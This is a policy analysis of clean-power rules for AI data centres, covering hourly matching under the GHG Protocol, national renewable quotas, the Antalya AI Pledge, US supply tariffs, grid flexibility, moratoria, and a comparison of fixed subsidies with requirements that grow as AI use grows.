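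In October 2025, GHG Protocol proposed that large companies match their clean-power purchases to their electricity use hour by hour, and buy only from plants that could plausibly deliver power to them. Smaller companies could continue to use annual matching, and existing long-term contracts would still count. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries by the end of January 2026. Support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups, while environmental groups and academics were split. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, so the result is better evidence of business opposition than of expert opinion.

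Opponents argued that the market-based method records the power a company buys, which need not be physically connected to the power it uses. They also expected stricter rules to discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Supporters wanted companies' claims to reflect real growth in clean power. Some thought the proposal was too weak because it had no additionality test, and asked that only newer projects receive credit.

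In July 2026, the protocol's standards board told its technical group to develop several market-based methods instead of settling on one. The electricity rules will also become part of a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization. GHG Protocol (2026) plans to consult in the second quarter of 2027 and publish in the last quarter of 2028, so the existing rules will probably last until then. Companies may eventually publish separate statements of their physical emissions, their contract-based emissions and the effects of their actions. In the solar example, separate statements could show both the 560 tonnes from gas at night and any emissions the midday exports avoided.

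The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, is moving sooner. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that it will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation each hour. This would reveal any gap but would not require companies to close it.

### Clean-power targets in China and Europe

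Some governments set a minimum share of clean electricity for data centres. In 2024, China's main planning agency set a target for new data centres in the country's national computing hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources by the end of 2025. A 2025 notice applied the 80% share to new data centres in the hubs and made green certificates the main way to show compliance. The policy's great strength is that the amount of green electricity required grows with each new data centre. But a company that relies on certificates can meet the target while drawing coal power at night, and older data centres and those outside the hubs aren't covered. The target could be met even if coal supplies nearly half the electricity for China's AI data centres in 2030, as the IEA projects.

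Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set a minimum renewable share for data centres of 50% from 2024 and 100% from 2027, also measured over the year. Ireland's 80% requirement may achieve more because the renewable energy has to be additional. The EU's 2023 standard for renewable hydrogen is stricter. It phases in a requirement to use new clean plants and, from 2030, to match their output hour by hour. Applying that standard to data centres would address both weaknesses of annual certificates, but at a higher cost.

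International commitments are much looser. The COP31 Presidency's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* invites countries, companies and other organisations to power AI sustainably, report its environmental effects and support its use in climate work. The Turkish hosts and the UN's telecommunications agency launched it at the climate talks on 16 November 2026 (ITU, 2026). allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026) reports that the pledge had 80 endorsements and 271 commitments by then.

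The pledge is voluntary and creates no new obligations. Governments can tick a box to show interest in progressively requiring zero- and low-emission power for AI, but the text sets no deadline, minimum share, or rules on matching or additionality. Signatories will review their collective progress at each annual climate conference until 2030. *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), a response from the World Resources Institute, a Washington research organisation, calls for the accountability that the pledge lacks. The pledge will affect emissions only if governments turn the optional commitment into law or make it a condition of public contracts.

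### Rules on own supply and special tariffs

American utilities and regulators have concentrated on who pays for new power plants and wires. In 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff under which a large new data centre pays for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. This commitment shrank the Ohio utility's queue of prospective demand. A Texas law passed the same year lets the grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency, but neither measure requires clean power.

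Other proposals would have data centres bring their own supply. In March 2026, the Trump administration issued a voluntary "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" for developers to do so. Ramanan (2026), in *“Bring Your Own Power” Can’t Fix Data Centers’ Emissions Problem*, warns that such policies could worsen local air quality and endanger state climate goals unless they limit emissions. In its critical report *Bidding Against Bezos* (2026), the environmental campaign group Food & Water Watch describes a proposal for PJM to auction 15-year contracts for new power plants. The plants would have to be able to deliver power to the data centres and run when needed, but they could burn gas.

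Developers often choose gas. Food & Water Watch cites Microsoft's 20-year agreement to buy power from a 2.67-gigawatt gas plant in West Texas. If the plant runs at 80% of capacity and emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, it will release about 7.5 million tonnes a year. An own-supply rule can protect households from the plant's cost but not its emissions. Without stronger clean-energy policies, fossil generation for data centres would raise annual carbon dioxide emissions from American power plants by 19 to 29%, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play* (2026).

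PennFuture's *Bring Your Own New Clean Energy* (2026) proposes a version of the rule for Pennsylvania that requires the new power to be clean. In *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM*, the environmental group NRDC calculates that building enough zero-emission power and batteries for PJM's data-centre boom could cost about as much as customers there are on track to pay old power plants. Nevada has a voluntary version, the Clean Transition Tariff, which Google developed with the utility NV Energy. Under the tariff, a large customer pays the extra cost of new clean plants, beginning with a 115-megawatt geothermal project.

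The plants can be built away from the data centre. Food & Water Watch calculates that running one gigawatt of computing around the clock on solar power would take nearly 20,000 acres of panels, which rules out on-site supply in most places. Operators can instead contract with plants elsewhere on the grid, provided the power lines can carry the electricity.

Food & Water Watch also oppose rules requiring data centres to supply their own clean power, because they think data centres would take renewable power that could have replaced fossil fuel for someone else. They cite research on bitcoin mining in which extra demand led to more renewable capacity but still raised total emissions. Whether the objection applies depends on what limits construction. If developers have good sites and grid connections but lack customers, demand from data centres can get new wind farms built. If a region can connect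 only two gigawatts a year and other buyers would take all of it, a data centre that signs for one gigawatt leaves them only one. Regulators would then need to add connections or transmission lines as well as require clean supply.

### Faster permits, transmission and storage

Quicker permits and grid connections make clean capacity cheaper and more useful. They can do the same for gas plants, and they let data centres open sooner. The effect on emissions therefore depends on which projects are waiting and which officials process first.

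New transmission lines can cut emissions substantially where limited grid capacity holds back clean power. Avila and colleagues modelled a small network in which a data centre uses 45 megawatts. A cheap clean plant could supply all of it, but one line can carry only 20 megawatts. Because electricity splits between every available path, the operator has to run the clean plant at 15 megawatts and a fossil plant at 30 to avoid overloading that line. The fossil plant emits 27 tonnes an hour. Each extra megawatt of line capacity lets the clean plant replace three megawatts of fossil output, which avoids 2.7 tonnes an hour, so another 10 megawatts would eliminate the need for fossil power.

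In the same network, one more megawatt of demand at the data centre would add 1.8 tonnes of emissions an hour, twice what the fossil plant emits per megawatt. This is because the operator would have to raise fossil output by two megawatts and cut clean output by one. Real grids have thousands of lines and more varied plants, so the benefits of a new line are usually smaller and harder to predict.

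Storage is valuable when clean power is plentiful at the wrong time. In Riepin and Brown's Irish case, long-duration storage lowers the extra cost of full hourly matching to 42%. They assumed that companies could store hydrogen in underground salt caverns, which is not possible everywhere. Batteries on a coal-heavy grid can raise emissions if owners charge them with cheap coal power at night and sell that power in the evening in place of gas power.

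### Flexible and relocated computing

A data centre can connect to a crowded grid sooner if it agrees to use less grid power during the few hours a year when supply is tight. Camus Energy (2025), with Princeton University's ZERO Lab and the software company encoord, studied these flexible connections at six sites in PJM. They could shorten the wait by up to five years in some cases, according to Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says*. Canary Media reports that federal regulators are pressing PJM to connect data centres faster without raising costs or risking blackouts, and that they increasingly see flexible connections as a way to do it.

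The data centre could cover those hours with batteries, solar panels or gas turbines, but that choice matters less for the climate than the earlier opening date. Running gas turbines at full power for 50 hours a year at a 100-megawatt site emits about 2,500 tonnes a year, at 0.5 tonnes per MWh. Opening five years early on a gas-heavy grid adds about 1.4 million tonnes. If the developer would otherwise have run on-site turbines throughout the wait, however, connecting early would tend to lower emissions, since grid power is usually no dirtier than power from the turbines and is often cleaner.

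Operators can also move computing to another time of day. In the solar example, shifting a fifth of the night's work into daylight would move 280 MWh and raise the hourly clean share from 42% to 53%. Emissions from gas power used at night would fall by 112 tonnes. However, total emissions would stay the same if the data centre used solar power that would otherwise have been exported to replace gas elsewhere. The data centre would also need 28% more servers to handle the extra daytime work, and some would stand idle at night. Chips are so expensive that few companies would do this just to use cheaper power.

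Senga, Wang and Knittel (2026) modelled data centres in the Mid-Atlantic, Texas and the western United States that could delay some work by up to 24 hours. This flexibility lowered power system costs in every scenario, but its effect on emissions varied. Data centres could move work to windy or sunny hours where renewables were plentiful, but where they were scarce, moving work away from the evening peak led coal and other steady plants to generate more. Moving 100 MWh of demand from gas power, which emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, to surplus solar saves 40 tonnes, while moving it to coal power, at one tonne per MWh, adds 60. Paying data centres to be flexible therefore reliably reduces costs, but it reliably cuts emissions only with a carbon price or an emissions signal.

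Moving work to a region with cleaner power can also shift emissions to other electricity buyers without reducing the total. *Carbon-Aware Data Center Workload Allocation* (2026) examines how buyers can reshuffle contracts. If a data centre moves next to an old hydroelectric dam and outbids a town for the dam's power, the town has to buy from another generator, perhaps a gas plant. The company reports lower emissions although the dam produces no more than before. The move helps only if the new region can increase its clean output, for example by using wind power that would have gone to waste.

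### Limits on new data centres

A moratorium reduces the amount of AI directly. In October 2026, Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) announced protests in many European countries to demand an immediate moratorium on large data centres. A moratorium works quickly, needs no carbon accounting, and gives a strained grid time to catch up.

A moratorium is also the bluntest of these policies, because it stops valuable and wasteful projects alike. Stopping a 100-megawatt data centre that would add 280,000 tonnes of emissions a year avoids $53 million of damage annually at $190 a tonne, or $76 per MWh it would have used. Leaving aside local harms, blocking the data centre is a net loss if its computing is worth more than $76 per MWh above its other costs, and much of it may be.

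Restrictions can also push some of the growth elsewhere. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019, and in the following years developers built heavily across the border in Johor, Malaysia, where the grid relies more on coal. Cheaper land in Johor also contributed to the shift. Singapore began accepting projects again in 2022, choosing among applicants partly by energy efficiency. Unlike an outright ban, such conditional limits give developers a reason to compete on clean power.

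### A fixed subsidy or a requirement that grows with AI

A government that wants more clean capacity for AI can either pay for a fixed amount or require developers to add some with every data centre they build. The choice matters because nobody can forecast AI's electricity use well. One forecast for American data centres in 2035 rose by 83% in seven months.

Suppose a government expects AI to use 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year and wants clean power to cover 80% of it. It could subsidise 80 TWh of new clean generation or require each developer to buy new clean power equal to 80% of its use. The table assumes that all the clean power is additional and that gas emitting 0.4 tonnes per MWh meets the rest of the demand.

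| AI's actual use (TWh) | Clean power, fixed subsidy (TWh) | Change in emissions, fixed subsidy (million tonnes) | Clean power, 80% requirement (TWh) | Change in emissions, 80% requirement (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | −12 | 40 | +4 |
| 100 | 80 | +8 | 80 | +8 |
| 200 | 80 | +48 | 160 | +16 |

The subsidy and the requirement lead to equal emissions if AI grows as forecast. If it grows twice as much as expected, emissions under the subsidy are three times those under the requirement. If it grows less than expected, emissions are lower under the subsidy, because the spare clean power replaces gas for other customers. This advantage disappears if the clean plants are connected only to the data centres and not to the grid.

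The policies also affect AI growth differently. If reliable clean power costs $70 per MWh and gas power costs $60, subsidising 80 TWh costs taxpayers $800 million a year. The requirement makes developers pay instead, raising their average price from $60 to $68. A subsidy large enough to make clean power cheaper than gas could lead to more AI, while the requirement slightly discourages it. Neither policy charges developers for the damage from their remaining gas use, as a carbon price would.

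The difference can be much larger when the supply of clean power determines whether frontier AI is profitable. In the earlier market-led example based on Gui and Dai's model, 42 TWh of clean energy encourages the developer to expand to 100 TWh and buy 58 TWh of fossil power. If 80% of the power had to be clean, that 42 TWh would support at most 52.5 TWh of AI. Expanding that far would lose money, so the developer would stay at 42 TWh and use no fossil power. Frontier AI would then have to wait for more clean capacity. On the model's assumption that AI prevents 15% of climate damage, this delay costs about $3.3 billion a year. If AI prevents none, the requirement instead saves about $2.3 billion.

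The effect of a clean-power requirement depends on what counts as clean power. If certificates from old wind farms count, developers can double their electricity use without adding any clean generation. Requiring them to match their use in every hour with power from new clean plants has far more effect, but the last few percent may cost more than they are worth until storage and round-the-clock clean plants become cheaper. In Riepin and Brown's model, a 90 to 95% hourly target avoids most of that extra cost. Regulators could start with that target, count only new clean plants on the same grid, and raise the target as the technology improves.

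Construction delays are the other weak point. When a developer can build a data centre in two years but must wait five years for a wind farm to be connected, a strict requirement becomes a temporary limit on AI, and companies will lobby for exemptions. A government could let data centres open on grid power if their developers have binding contracts for clean plants and pay a charge for each year those plants are late. A charge of $76 per MWh would equal the climate damage from gas power, valued at $190 per tonne of CO2, and would give developers a reason to finish the clean plants.
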